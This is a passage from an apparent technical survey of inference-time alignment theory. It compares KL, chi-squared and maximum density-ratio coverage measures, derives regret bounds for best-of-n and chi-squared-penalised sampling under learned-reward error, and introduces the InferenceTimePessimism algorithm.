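This hard pair changes with n. For each commonly used divergence that grows faster than linearly in w, Block and Polyanskiy also construct a fixed pair that is hard at all sample sizes, though the bound is slightly weaker. Divergences that grow only linearly, such as total variation, guarantee even less than KL. If the comparator gives 1% of its probability to responses that the base model cannot produce, the total variation distance between them may be only 0.01, but no number of draws from the base model can imitate the comparator more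 closely than that.

C is therefore more useful than KL when we know only one number about a comparator, because a bound on C limits the number of draws to a practical multiple of C/ε. If we know the full distribution of w, E_M is the better choice.

### Importance sampling and the e^KL rule

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, find that about e^KL draws are necessary and sufficient in a fairly general setting. This well-known result appears to contradict the analysis above, since e^KL is about three in the rare-set case.

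Importance sampling estimates the comparator's average of some function g instead of returning a response. The estimate is the average of w(y)g(y) over n base-model draws, and it is unbiased because π_ref(y)w(y) = π*(y). The usual way to choose n is from the estimate's variance, which is (C − 1)/n when g is 1 everywhere. By this criterion, a number of draws much larger than C is always enough, but Chatterjee and Diaconis point out that it is often far more than necessary.

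Their theorem replaces the variance with the distribution of log w under the comparator, whose mean is KL. With n = e^(KL + s) draws, for any s ≥ 0, the expected absolute error is at most the root-mean-square of g under the comparator times

e^(−s/4) + 2√Pr(log w > KL + s/2)

For the converse, they take n = e^(KL − s) and g = 1, whose true average is 1. The chance that the estimate reaches even 1 − δ is at most

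e^(−s/2) + Pr(log w ≤ KL − s/2)/(1 − δ)

Both probabilities are under the comparator. The e^KL rule follows only if both are small for a modest s, meaning that log w is concentrated around its mean. Nearly all the comparator's responses then have density ratios near e^KL, and the base model produces such responses about once every e^KL draws. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) also notes that the theorem is more precise than the threshold in its abstract, which mentions only e^KL.

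The same condition makes e^KL roughly right for imitation. In the flat case, log w takes a single value under the comparator, e^KL is 100, and the smallest cutoff is 99. The KL cutoff of 3 × 10^200 in the table is so much larger because it must also cover comparators whose log w is spread out. In the rare-set case, log w is 11.5 for a tenth of the comparator's responses and −0.1 for the rest. Its mean, the KL, is 1.06, which is far from 11.5 and well above −0.1, and e^KL is about 3. Three draws would almost always give an estimate of zero for the comparator's probability of the rare set, which is 0.1.

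Long responses can produce the required concentration, because log w is then a sum of many small contributions. Chatterjee and Diaconis illustrate this with binomial distributions. Suppose a response consists of 1,000 independent choices between two options, and the comparator picks the first option 60% of the time while the base model picks it 50% of the time. KL is about 20 nats, so e^KL is about 560 million, whereas C is about 10^17. As the number of choices N grows, KL grows in proportion to N, but the spread of log w grows only in proportion to √N. The ratio of the log of the required number of draws to KL therefore approaches 1, and that log stays well below log C.

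At N = 1,000, the standard deviation of log w is about 6.3 nats, which is still large enough to matter. Imitating the comparator to within 0.01 takes a cutoff of several hundred trillion, far more than e^KL but far less than the 10^19 that C/ε gives. *Entropy minimizing distributions are worst-case optimal importance proposals* (2022) accordingly describes the e^KL rule as holding on a logarithmic scale, and suggests that a conservative user might still prefer to minimise the variance.

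Concentration is also a strong assumption for language models. If a comparator sometimes takes an approach the base model almost never takes, the density ratios will form two clusters, however long the responses are. The theorem concerns only one function at a time. Block and Polyanskiy consider it too weak for estimating the averages of a large class of functions at once, and prove a bound for that problem in terms of chi-squared.

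### The coverage profile and best-of-n

No single average can replace the distribution of w. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, use that distribution directly. Their coverage profile is the comparator's probability that w is at least M:

Cov_M = Pr(w ≥ M)

A lower value of the profile Cov_M means better coverage. The profile describes the entire upper tail of log w, whereas KL is only the mean of log w. The profile is also close to the excess mass E_M. E_M is never more than Cov_M, because it subtracts the part of the probability that lies below the cap, and it is at least half of Cov_2M, because w − M is at least w/2 wherever w is at least 2M.

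So far the developer has had to know w, but best-of-n doesn't require this if the reward is exact. Best-of-n returns a response with the highest reward in a batch, so it does at least as well as rejection sampling would on the same batch. This argument fails if the reward model is imperfect. With exact rewards between 0 and 1, Chen and colleagues show that if Cov_M is at most one half, 2M log(1/ε) draws keep the regret of best-of-n below Cov_M + ε. They also prove that for any n of at least 2, its regret is at least half of Cov_2n for some right-or-wrong reward. Good coverage in this sense is therefore sufficient for low regret, and necessary for low regret under the least favourable reward.

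Chen and colleagues apply these results to pre-training. The comparator is now the distribution that generated the training data, and the base model is what training produces. Developers usually judge a base model by its cross-entropy, the average of −log π_ref(y) over the data, which equals KL plus a constant that doesn't depend on the model. The KL cutoff implies that best-of-n needs about exp(KL/ε) draws. KL for a whole response tends to grow with its length, so long responses would need exponentially many draws.

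The prediction can be far too pessimistic. Suppose a model has two possible responses, one of which has probability 1 in 10,000 in the data, and training uses 1,000 examples. There is a 90% chance that the rare response never appears in those examples. If it doesn't, a model that fits them as closely as possible gives it probability zero, which makes KL, C and C_∞ all infinite. But the coverage profile is only 0.0001 at every M above about 1, and best-of-n loses almost nothing.

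Chen and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. Their bound on the coverage profile of a maximum-likelihood model does not depend explicitly on response length, and its main term shrinks as 1/log M. For KL, they construct a family of simple language models in which the divergence after n training examples is at least the response length divided by 4n, with probability at least one quarter. The coverage bound assumes that the model class contains the true data distribution, which is a considerable idealisation for internet text.

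Good coverage of the data helps with a task only if the data contain good responses. If 10% of the data's responses to a prompt are correct, the comparator that gives only those responses has a density ratio of 10 against the data. Chen and colleagues show that the comparator's coverage profile at M is then at most about ten times the data's profile at M/10.

Experiments tested the theory by training small transformers to find paths through layered graphs. In one experiment, 90% of the graphs followed one rule for choosing between valid paths and 10% followed the opposite rule. The model could not learn to tell the two kinds apart. KL improved throughout training, but the coverage profile improved at first and then got worse, as the model neglected the rarer rule. The two measures predicted best-of-n success about equally well when n was small, but the coverage profile predicted it better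 when n was large.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose the model follows the common rule with probability a and the other rule otherwise, whatever the graph.

| | a = 0.9 | a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| KL (nats) | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Coverage profile at M = 5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Success with one draw | 82% | 50% |
| Success with five draws | 94.1% | 96.9% |

Setting a = 0.9 minimises KL and is much better for a single draw. With five draws, the even split is better because it gives both rules a reasonable chance of appearing.

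A second experiment varied the path length, using graphs with 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers. Five per cent of the graphs followed a rule too hard for the model to learn. KL at the end of training grew in proportion to the length, while the coverage profile did not change. The hard graphs have a fork in half of their layers, so a model that guesses at each fork has a density ratio of 2^4 with 8 layers and 2^12 with 24. The larger ratios raise KL, but the hard graphs can add at most 0.05 to the coverage profile.

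The experiments support the theory, but they use synthetic tasks designed to expose the difference between the two measures, so they don't show how often cross-entropy misleads developers of large models. The coverage profile is also harder to use in practice because it depends on the unknown probabilities of the data distribution, while cross-entropy needs only the model's own probabilities.

Chen and colleagues use a tournament to choose between saved versions of a model. For each version, they find the rival that most often gives the training responses at least M times as much probability as that version does, then select the version for which this worst-case frequency is lowest. In the first graph experiment, the versions selected by the tournament performed better with best-of-n than those selected by KL.

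## Lower bounds for any sampling method and why chi-squared makes them tight

A method that knows every density ratio can imitate the comparator closely, given enough draws. Real methods can use only the learned reward to infer which responses the comparator would favour, and errors in that reward set a lower bound on regret that holds for any number of draws. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that this bound is proportional to √C × ε_RM, and that any method may need about 1/ε_RM draws to get near it.

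### The sample-and-evaluate model

Proving a lower bound for every sampling method requires defining what a method may do. In the sample-and-evaluate model, introduced earlier with best-of-n, a method can only draw responses and see their probabilities and learned rewards. Each draw is one query, and methods are measured only by their number of queries, N, so work such as sorting the batch or solving an equation doesn't count. Sriraman and Block justify this measure by pointing out that current software can draw and score many responses in parallel.

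Best-of-n and rejection sampling fit the query model. It excludes other steps a developer might take, such as collecting new preference labels, retraining the base model, rewriting a response, or scoring a response before it is finished. No query returns the true reward.

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) used an earlier version of the model, in which a method works on a whole set of prompts and receives each response with its log-probability. The paper's lower bounds cover both methods that draw the same number of responses for every prompt and adaptive methods that adjust the number for each prompt during sampling.

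### A floor on regret that more draws cannot lower

Suppose the base model's responses fall into 100 groups, each with probability 0.01, and the learned reward is the same for every response. The true reward is higher by Δ in one group, but the method has no information about which one. The method's probabilities for the 100 groups add up to 1, so it gives some group a probability of at most 0.01. If that group is the one with the higher reward, a comparator that always picks from it has an expected true reward at least 0.99Δ higher than the method's.

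The reward model in this example is fairly accurate. If its constant output equals the average true reward, its root-mean-square error ε_RM is Δ × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 0.0995Δ. The regret is therefore at least 9.95 × ε_RM. The comparator has C = 100, so this factor is √(C − 1). No number of draws would help, because draws only provide information about the base model and the learned reward, neither of which identifies the good group.

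Proposition 2.3 of Huang, Block and colleagues extends this to any base model. Fix a coverage level C* of at least 16 that some distribution over responses reaches. For every method, there is then a true reward, a learned reward with error ε_RM and a comparator with a coefficient of at most C* such that

regret ≥ ¼ × √(C* × ε_RM²)

With C* = 100 and ε_RM = 0.02, the lower bound is 0.05. It does not depend on the number of queries, and it holds even when the base model and the learned reward are completely known.

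The proof sets the learned reward to zero for every response. The method's output distribution then cannot depend on the true reward, so the proof can choose the true reward and the comparator afterwards. Let w* and w_out be the density ratios of the comparator and the output against the base model, and let d be the root-mean-square difference between them under the base model. The worst true reward is

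r*(y) = ε_RM × (w*(y) − w_out(y)) / d

The root-mean-square size of r* is ε_RM, as required. The comparator's expected reward minus the method's is the base model's average of r* × (w* − w_out), which equals ε_RM × d because the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality holds with equality here. The last step is to find a comparator for which d is large, and the choice depends on how far the method's output has moved from the base model.

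- If C_out is above C*/8, the comparator is the base model itself. Its density ratio is 1 everywhere, so d² is C_out − 1. This is more than C*/8 − 1, which is at least C*/16 when C* is at least 16. Taking the square root gives the factor of one quarter.
- If C_out is at most C*/8, the comparator is a mixture of the base model and a more extreme distribution, with a coefficient between C*/2 and C*. The root-mean-square of a density ratio is the square root of its coefficient, so by the triangle inequality d is at least √(C*/2) − √(C*/8). This equals √(C*/8), or about 0.35 × √C*.

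A cautious method therefore misses gains that a good comparator could have made, and a bold one risks doing worse than the base model. The proof in the appendix assumes only C* ≥ 8, but the step from C*/8 − 1 to C*/16 requires C* ≥ 16.

The proposition requires the comparator to be chosen after the method. A method that knew the comparator in advance could imitate it and have almost no regret, however inaccurate the reward model. *Privacy Without Regret* restates the proposition without saying when the comparator is chosen, and the restatement is false if the comparator is fixed before the method.

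The proof also does not keep the true reward between the usual limits of 0 and R_max. The formula for r* gives negative values wherever the method's probability is higher than the comparator's. Adding a constant to both rewards would remove the negative values but would not narrow the range. The extreme distribution in the mixture puts all its probability on the base model's least likely response. If that response has probability 10^−470, its true reward can be of order 10^235 × ε_RM. In the example with 100 groups, the true rewards differ by only about 10 × ε_RM, so they fit in the allowed range whenever ε_RM is below about a tenth of R_max.

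Returning several responses can lower the floor. Di, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-Majority*, let a method submit k responses and count only the best one, as when a student may hand in several answers to a maths problem. If C is at least 2k, the worst-case regret of every method is at least of order

ε_opt + √(C × ε_RM² / k)

where ε_opt is the learned reward's error on the correct response. The factor 1/k appears because all k submissions now have to be bad. If each has a base probability of about 1/C and an error of size Δ, together they add kΔ²/C to the mean squared error, so Δ can be at most ε_RM × √(C/k). Four submissions halve this term. They do nothing for ε_opt, which can itself be as large as √C × ε_RM, and in that case extra submissions do not change the order of the floor.

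### A separate limit on the number of draws

A method can't return a good response that it never draws, even with a perfect reward model. Theorem 4.2 of Huang, Block and colleagues quantifies this limit when R_max is 1 and ε_RM is at most one quarter. For any N up to about 1/ε_RM, there is a problem in which the comparator's coefficient C is at most logarithmic in 1/ε_RM, yet every method with N queries has a regret of at least about 1/N, up to logarithmic factors. To bring regret down to the order of √C × ε_RM, a method therefore needs about 1/ε_RM draws, again up to logarithmic factors. At ε_RM = 0.001, that is on the order of 1,000 draws.

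The proof uses the capped exponential pair from the worked examples, where the base model gives response i probability 3/4^i and the comparator gives it 2^−i up to a cut-off, here set at 10. Responses beyond number 10 have a total probability of 1/4^10, about one in a million, under the base model and 1/1,024 under the comparator. Suppose these responses have reward 1 and all others have reward 0. With N = 512 draws, a method has at most a 1 in 2,048 chance of seeing any response with reward 1, so its regret is at least 1/1,024 − 1/2,048 = 1/2,048, which equals 1/(4N). The coefficient C is only 4.3 in this example.

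Huang, Block and colleagues use slightly different rewards and include some reward-model error, but this calculation also works when the learned reward is exact. The error ε_RM appears in the theorem only because it sets the target for regret. Once regret is as low as the reward errors allow, more draws can do little to reduce it.

C is nearly constant in the theorem, so the theorem doesn't show how the number of draws depends on coverage. The two-outcome pair that Block and Polyanskiy used for imitation gives a lower bound that does. Suppose only the rare outcome has a reward of 1, and its probability is 2δ under the comparator and 4δ²/C under the base model. The comparator's coefficient is then about C. To keep regret to at most δ, a method must return the rare outcome with probability at least δ. With N draws, that probability is at most 4Nδ²/C, so the method needs at least C/(4δ) draws.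 Setting δ to √C × ε_RM gives a minimum of √C/(4ε_RM) draws, which is 125 when C = 100 and ε_RM = 0.02.

For a fixed target such as δ = 1/4, the same formula gives C draws. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) proves a lower bound of this order for methods that receive rewards only for complete responses. If such a method's output is within a total variation distance of 1/4 of the target distribution on every problem with coverage level C, it must make a number of reward evaluations proportional to C. The proof uses a hidden random set of good responses and shows that a method with at most C/40 evaluations has, on average, at most a one in four chance of seeing any of them.

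The two limits have different remedies. In the example with 100 groups, only a better reward model would lower the regret, however many draws are taken. In the capped exponential example, the reward model may already be perfect, and only more draws help. Sriraman and Block also separate the two limits when they analyze win rates, since their bound on draws assumes that the learned and true rewards are equal.

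### Why chi-squared gives the tighter bound

A lower bound is tight if some method has an upper bound of the same size in the same quantity. The earlier calculation for penalised training gives such an upper bound. A policy that maximises the learned reward minus the chi-squared penalty, with the best β, has a regret of at most √(C − 1) × ε_RM, which matches Proposition 2.3 up to a constant factor. This match alone does not explain why the quantity should be C rather than C_∞ or e^KL.

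The example with 100 groups can't show which measure the lower bound depends on, because its comparator is flat and all three measures equal 100. The analysis by Di and colleagues can't show this either, because it assumes a single best response y* and a comparator that always gives it. As they point out, C and C_∞ then both equal 1/π_ref(y*), and so does e^KL.

The rare-set case does separate the measures. The base model's responses fall into a million sets, each with probability 10^−6, and the learned reward is again constant. The true reward is higher by Δ on one hidden set, and the comparator picks from that set with probability 0.1. The reward-model error is about Δ/1,000. The method must give at least one set a probability of at most 10^−6, so if that is the hidden set, regret is at least about 0.1Δ, or 100 × ε_RM.

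The table compares this floor with the value each measure would predict. All figures are multiples of ε_RM. The last row uses the more extreme rare set, which has probability 10^−12 under the base model and 0.001 under the comparator.

| Hidden set | √(e^KL) | √C | √C_∞ | Regret no method can avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat case | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9.95 |
| Rare-set case | 1.7 | 100 | 316 | 100 |
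| More extreme rare set | 1.01 | 1,000 | 31,623 | 1,000 |

An upper bound of √(e^KL) × ε_RM would be false, since no method can achieve it in the last two rows. Multiplying it by a constant or using another function of KL would not fix this, because making the set rarer can drive KL towards zero while the ratio of unavoidable regret to ε_RM grows without limit. An upper bound of √C_∞ × ε_RM is true, because C never exceeds C_∞, but it is three times too large in the second row and more than thirty times too large in the third.

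The agreement with √C is not special to comparators with one rare set. Split the base model's output into many equally likely pieces and choose any list of density ratios for them, with average 1. The comparator is one arrangement of this list over the pieces, and the method does not know which. Let the learned reward be constant, and let the true reward be that constant plus

k × (w(y) − 1), where k = ε_RM / √(C − 1)

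The variance of w under the base model is C − 1, so the reward-model error is exactly ε_RM. The average of w under the comparator is C, so the comparator's expected reward exceeds the constant by k(C − 1) = √(C − 1) × ε_RM. Each piece has a density ratio of 1 when averaged over all possible arrangements, so the method does no better than the constant on average. Its regret is therefore at least √(C − 1) × ε_RM for at least one arrangement.

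This exactly matches the upper bound for the chi-squared penalty. KL and C_∞ are also the same for every arrangement, but once C is known, they provide no further information about the worst-case regret. Two lists with the same C have the same worst-case regret even if one's maximum density ratio is a thousand times larger.

Bounds that use the maximum density ratio, C_∞, can also be tight in a weaker sense. Among all comparators with C_∞ of at most 100, the flat ones have a floor of about 10 × ε_RM, so nobody could improve a bound of √C_∞ × ε_RM for the whole class. But C also gives the right answer for the comparators that are not flat. For the capped exponential comparator with a cut-off of 30, √C is 3.3 and √C_∞ is 32,768. A developer who had only the C_∞ bound would conclude that competing with this comparator was hopeless unless the reward model was almost perfect.

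### What the result depends on

These bounds describe the worst case over a class of problems, so they don't imply that regret is near √C × ε_RM for a particular prompt and reward model. In the hard problems, the learned reward carries no useful information and the true reward is chosen to exploit the method's weaknesses, but real reward models usually distinguish good responses from bad ones to some extent. Di and colleagues list bounds that adapt to the individual problem as future work.

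The role of chi-squared also depends on the assumption about squared error, as Sriraman and Block point out. If the assumption were about mean absolute error instead, the lower bound on regret in the rare-set case would match C_∞. When the learned reward equals the true reward outside the hidden set, the mean absolute error is Δ/1,000,000, and the unavoidable regret of 0.1Δ is 100,000 times as large.

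The lower bound may not apply if the errors have a known shape. *Privacy Without Regret* assumes the errors are normally distributed under the base model and studies a method that adds random noise to the learned rewards before picking the highest. With many draws, this method behaves like a policy with a KL penalty. The paper proves that the method's regret is of order √C × ε_RM and describes this as matching the lower bound. But the hard problems used to prove the lower bound do not have normal errors, so the match does not show that the rate is the best possible under the paper's assumption.

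When errors are normal with mean zero, KL is the better measure, at least for quality. The earlier bound for light-tailed errors limits the change in the average error to √(2KL) × ε_RM. Using this bound in place of the Cauchy–Schwarz step, and choosing the best weight for the KL penalty, gives a regret of at most 2√(2KL) × ε_RM. In the rare-set case, that is 2.9 × ε_RM instead of 100 × ε_RM. However, the paper's guarantee requires at least about e^((R_max + ε_RM)/σ) draws, where σ is the scale of the noise and its recommended value is ε_RM/√C. With R_max = 1, C = 100 and ε_RM = 0.02, that is more than 10^220 draws.

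A limit on rewards also weakens the floor when the reward model is poor. In the rare-set case, Δ is about 1,000 × ε_RM and cannot exceed R_max, so the floor of 100 × ε_RM applies only while ε_RM is at most about R_max/1,000. For larger ε_RM, √C × ε_RM overstates the possible regret, because even the unaltered base model's regret is at most about 0.1 × R_max.

For similar reasons, an infinite C does not make a comparator hopeless. One can replace it with a truncated version that has a finite coefficient and nearly the same expected reward. Take the exponential-tail case with t = 1/2, cap the density ratio at M = 1,000 and redistribute the lost probability in proportion to the base model. The lost probability is the excess mass, 1/(4M) = 0.00025, so the expected reward changes by at most 0.00025 × R_max. The truncated comparator has a coefficient of

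½ log(2M) + ¼ ≈ 4.05

With the best β for this truncated comparator, the chi-squared-penalised policy therefore has regret of at most 1.75 × ε_RM + 0.00025 × R_max against the original comparator. Raising M to one million divides the second term by 1,000 and raises the first only to about 2.6 × ε_RM.

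## Best-of-n under average and worst-case coverage

A policy with a well-chosen chi-squared penalty has regret of order √C × ε_RM, the lowest that any method can guarantee. Best-of-n is simpler, and its only setting is n. Huang, Block and colleagues show that choosing n involves a tradeoff. Increasing n makes the batch more likely to contain a response as good as the comparator's, but it also moves the output further from the base model, and the learned reward is most accurate close to that model.

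A small n limits the effect of reward errors. The density ratio of best-of-n is at most n, so its chi-squared coefficient is too, and the average error on the responses it returns is at most √n × ε_RM. Errors of roughly this size are possible. If the base model produces an overrated response with probability 1/n, an error of Δ on that response adds only Δ²/n to the mean squared error, so Δ can be as large as √n × ε_RM. That response appears in about 63% of batches of n draws, and best-of-n returns it if its learned reward is the highest in the batch.

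### The two-term regret bound

Huang, Block and colleagues bound the regret by comparing best-of-n with a rejection sampler that uses the same n draws and the density ratio of each. This sampler appears only in the proof.

1. With a cutoff of M, the rejection sampler's expected true reward is below the comparator's by at most R_max × (E_M + e^(−n(1 − E_M)/M)).
2. Best-of-n has at least as high an expected learned reward as the rejection sampler, because it returns the highest-scoring response in the batch. If the sampler rejects the whole batch, it returns a fresh draw, which on average scores no higher than the best of n.
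3. Converting from learned to true reward adds the average error under each method's output. For best-of-n this is at most √n × ε_RM. For the rejection sampler it is at most (2√C + 1) × ε_RM if E_M is at most one half, because an accepted response then has at most twice its probability under the comparator.

The excess mass E_M is at most C/M. Setting M to n/(2 log(2R_max/ε_RM)) makes the exponential term negligible, and adding up the three steps gives

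regret ≤ 2R_max C log(2R_max/ε_RM)/n + √n × ε_RM + (2√C + 1.5) × ε_RM

This holds when n is at least 4C log(2R_max/ε_RM). Since n is then larger than C, the last term is at most a constant times the one before it. Without constants, the bound is Theorem 3.1 of Huang, Block and colleagues:

R_max C log(R_max/ε_RM)/n + √n × ε_RM

The first term is the cost of missing good responses, and the second is the cost of reward errors. They are equal when n is (R_max C log(R_max/ε_RM)/ε_RM)^(2/3), and each is then

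(R_max C ε_RM² log(R_max/ε_RM))^(1/3)

The table shows the two terms for R_max = 1, C = 10 and ε_RM = 0.01, ignoring constants.

| n | Cost of missing good responses | Cost of reward errors | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 277 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The tuned rate is therefore about 0.17, with n near 280, while the best achievable rate, √C × ε_RM, is about 0.03. These rates omit constant factors, so they are not guarantees. With the constants from the proof, the bound at n = 277 is about 0.63, or 0.34 with the sharper inequality E_M ≤ C/(4M).

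Apart from the logarithm, the tuned rate exceeds the best achievable one by a factor of (R_max/(√C × ε_RM))^(1/3). This factor grows as the reward model improves. Reducing ε_RM tenfold divides the best achievable rate, √C × ε_RM, by ten but the best-of-n rate by only about 4.6.

Tuning n also requires knowing C. A developer who set n as if C were 1 would draw about 60 responses in this example. The bound's term for missing good responses would then be 0.77, so the bound would guarantee almost nothing.

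### A better rate when the density ratio is bounded

If C_∞ is finite, the rejection sampler can use it as the cutoff. No comparator probability is then lost, so E_M is zero and only the exponential remains in the first step of the proof. Theorem 3.4 of Huang, Block and colleagues states that, for n of at least C_∞, the regret is at most a constant times

R_max e^(−n/C_∞) + √n × ε_RM

With n = C_∞ log(R_max/ε_RM), the exponential term falls to ε_RM, and the regret is of order √(C_∞ log(R_max/ε_RM)) × ε_RM. Up to the logarithmic factor, the regret is again proportional to ε_RM rather than to ε_RM^(2/3).

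For a flat comparator with C = C_∞ = 10 and the same reward error, n is 46 and the main term is 0.07, about twice the best achievable rate. This comparator gives each of its responses ten times as often as the base model does. After a few tens of draws, the batch almost certainly contains one of them, and the developer can stop before reward errors do much harm. An uneven comparator may get some of its reward from many increasingly rare responses. More draws then keep adding a little reward, and the reward lost by stopping early shrinks only as 1/n.

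The capped exponential comparator with a cut-off of 27 also has C = 10, but its C_∞ is about 134 million. Applying Theorem 3.4 would require about 620 million draws and give a regret bound of 249, far above the full reward range of 1. Theorem 3.1 still gives a rate of 0.17.

Huang, Block and colleagues also prove a version that uses the curve of E_M directly. For the capped exponential comparator, E_M is close to 1/(4M) until M approaches the cap, whereas the bound from C is 10/M. Using the curve reduces the penalty for missing good responses about fortyfold and the tuned rate by a factor of about 3.4. But E_M falls only as 1/M, so the regret bound still shrinks as ε_RM^(2/3).

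### Why no fixed n reaches the best rate

The slower rate is a real weakness of best-of-n, not the result of a loose proof. Theorem 3.2 of Huang, Block and colleagues gives two lower bounds, and the first concerns large n. For every n, there is a problem where C and C_∞ are both 2 but the regret of best-of-n is at least a constant times √n × ε_RM, or at least a constant once that product exceeds 1.

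The problem has three possible responses:

- a good response with base probability 1/2 and true reward 1, which the comparator always gives
- an overrated response with base probability 1/(2n), which has the highest learned reward but a true reward of 1 − √n × ε_RM
- a filler response with a reward of zero.

The overrated response is so rare that it accounts for only half of the allowed mean squared error, but it appears in at least 39% of batches. For n = 1,000 and ε_RM = 0.01, the loss is 0.32 whenever it appears, so regret is at least 0.12. On the same problem, ten draws would give a regret of about 0.003, because they almost always include the good response and seldom include the overrated one.

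The theorem uses a different problem for each n. On any fixed problem of this kind, regret eventually levels off, here at 0.32. Whether extra draws help or hurt on a real prompt depends on how the scores of good and bad responses are distributed. Yano and colleagues sort the behaviour of best-of-n on verifiable problems into four patterns, including steady improvement and reward hacking. They also derive a criterion that uses only the learned rewards to estimate the risk of drawing too many responses. Their theory describes behaviour at large n, and they leave open how to tell from real data when n is large enough for it to apply.

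The other lower bound in Theorem 3.2 states that for every n there is a problem on which best-of-n has a regret of at least order ε_RM^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. The proof uses the capped exponential pair and treats small and large n separately:

- If n is below about ε_RM^(−2/3), only responses beyond a certain point in the sequence earn any reward. The batch contains them too rarely to match the comparator, and regret is at least of order 1/n, which is at least ε_RM^(2/3).
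- If n is above that threshold, the reward model overrates one response whose base probability is about 3/n and underrates all the others. Best-of-n returns the overrated response in about 95% of batches, which costs order √n × ε_RM, again at least ε_RM^(2/3).

This proof caps the density ratio at a value of order 1/ε_RM, so C grows with the logarithm of 1/ε_RM and is not strictly constant.

A simpler pair of prompts shows the same conflict with C of at most about 10 and ε_RM of at most 0.01. On the first prompt, a rare set of responses has a reward of 1 and all others have a reward of 0. The comparator produces a response from the rare set 10% of the time, the base model does so 0.11% of the time, and the learned reward is exact. On the second prompt, 2% of the base model's output is overrated, with a true reward of 0.43 but a learned reward just above 0.5. All other responses have a true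 reward of 0.5. The comparator for this prompt is the base model without the overrated responses.

With 50 draws or fewer, best-of-n finds the rare set at most 5.4% of the time, so its regret on the first prompt is at least 0.046. With 50 or more, it returns an overrated response at least 63% of the time, so its regret on the second prompt is at least 0.044. So no n brings regret below 0.044 on both prompts. The chi-squared-penalised policy with β = 0.003 has regret of at most 0.03 on both.

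The difference is modest at this level of reward error, but it grows as ε_RM falls. The same two kinds of prompt also show that the dependence on C is correct. Reducing regret to δ can take C/(4δ) draws, as the two-outcome pair showed earlier. With that many draws, overrated responses can cause regret of about √(C/(4δ)) × ε_RM on another prompt. Setting this regret equal to δ gives δ of order (C × ε_RM²)^(1/3), which matches the upper bound apart from the logarithm.

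So even a developer who knows C and ε_RM exactly can't choose an n that guarantees the best rate. The theorem doesn't rule out tuning n separately for each prompt, but that would require some information about the true reward. The theorem also applies only to expected reward. For win rate, Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal.

### How far best-of-n moves from the base model

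The three coverage measures also describe how far the output of best-of-n is from the base model. With continuous rewards, recall that the density ratio is nq^(n−1) for a response that outscores a fraction q of the base model's output, so C_∞ = n. Since q is uniform between 0 and 1 under the base model, averaging the squared ratio gives

C = ∫ n²q^(2n−2) dq = n²/(2n − 1)

For KL, we need the average of log n + (n − 1) log q over the output of best-of-n. The average of log q there is −1/n, so

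KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The table gives these values, along with the average error on the returned response as a multiple of ε_RM. The worst case is √C. The last column assumes that all responses have the same true reward and that the errors are normal with mean zero.

| n | KL (nats) | C | C_∞ | Worst-case error | Error if normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 5.3 | 10 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 50 | 100 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
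| 1,000 | 5.9 | 500 | 1,000 | 22 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 71 | 3.9 |

KL grows logarithmically in n, while the worst-case error grows as √n. Each tenfold increase in n therefore adds about 2.3 nats to KL and multiplies the worst-case error by about √10. Going from 100 draws to 10,000 slightly more than doubles KL but increases the worst-case error tenfold. For large n, the worst-case error is about 1.17 × e^(KL/2) × ε_RM, so each additional nat raises it by about 65%. A developer who treats KL as a distance could easily miss this growth because KL rises so slowly.

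KL is a much better guide when the errors are normally distributed. At n = 100, the earlier bound of √(2KL) × ε_RM is 2.7 × ε_RM, close to the actual 2.5 × ε_RM. Even then, as *Privacy Without Regret* points out, the error grows without limit as n increases.

The KL formula is also only an upper bound in general. Many papers have treated it as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) show in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it can be far too high. In their example, the base model gives two responses equally often, and one has a higher reward. Best-of-n returns the better response with probability 1 − 2^−n, so its true KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 3.6 at n = 100 and keeps growing with n. C and C_∞ never exceed 2 here, so the worst-case error is at most 1.4 × ε_RM instead of 7.1 × ε_RM. *Information Theoretic Guarantees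 For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* accordingly lists the formulas for KL and the chi-squared divergence as upper bounds.

The KL formula is accurate when a batch is unlikely to contain the same response twice. Beirami and colleagues prove that it exceeds the true KL by at most 2n(n − 1) times the chance that two independent draws coincide. If that chance is one in a million, the gap at n = 100 is at most 0.02 nats. The formula is therefore often close for long responses, but it can be far too high for short answers or for a model that nearly always gives the same response. For these cases, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate that uses the base probability of the response that best-of-n returns, and it closely follows the true KL in their two-response example.

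Researchers usually compare alignment methods by plotting reward against KL, but even when the KL is exact, two methods with the same KL can differ greatly in their exposure to reward errors. With n = 7 and continuous rewards, best-of-n has a KL of 1.09 nats and a C of 3.8, so its average error is at most 1.9 × ε_RM. A trained model that matched the comparator in the rare-set case would have almost the same KL, 1.06 nats, but its average error could be 100 × ε_RM.

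## Sampling with a chi-squared penalty

Best-of-n uses n both to search for good responses and to limit how far the output moves from the base model. Huang, Block and colleagues separate these two roles in an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism, where a penalty weight β limits the movement and n only determines the amount of computation. Without any training, the algorithm approximately samples from the policy that maximises learned reward minus a chi-squared penalty. Its worst-case regret is within a constant factor of the lowest that any method can guarantee.

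### The algorithm

The target is the same policy that the chi-squared penalty βD gives in training. If λ absorbs the constant 1 from the earlier formula, its density ratio is

w(y) = max(0, (r̂(y) − λ)/β)

Responses that score below the threshold λ get zero probability. The λ that makes the probabilities sum to 1 depends on how the base model's scores are distributed, so the algorithm estimates it from a sample:

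1. Draw n responses from the base model and score them.
2. Find the λ at which the average weight w over these responses is 1.
3. Set M = (R_max − λ)/β, the largest weight that any response could have.
4. Draw up to n new responses, accept each with probability w(y)/M, and return the first accepted one. If all n fail, return one further draw.

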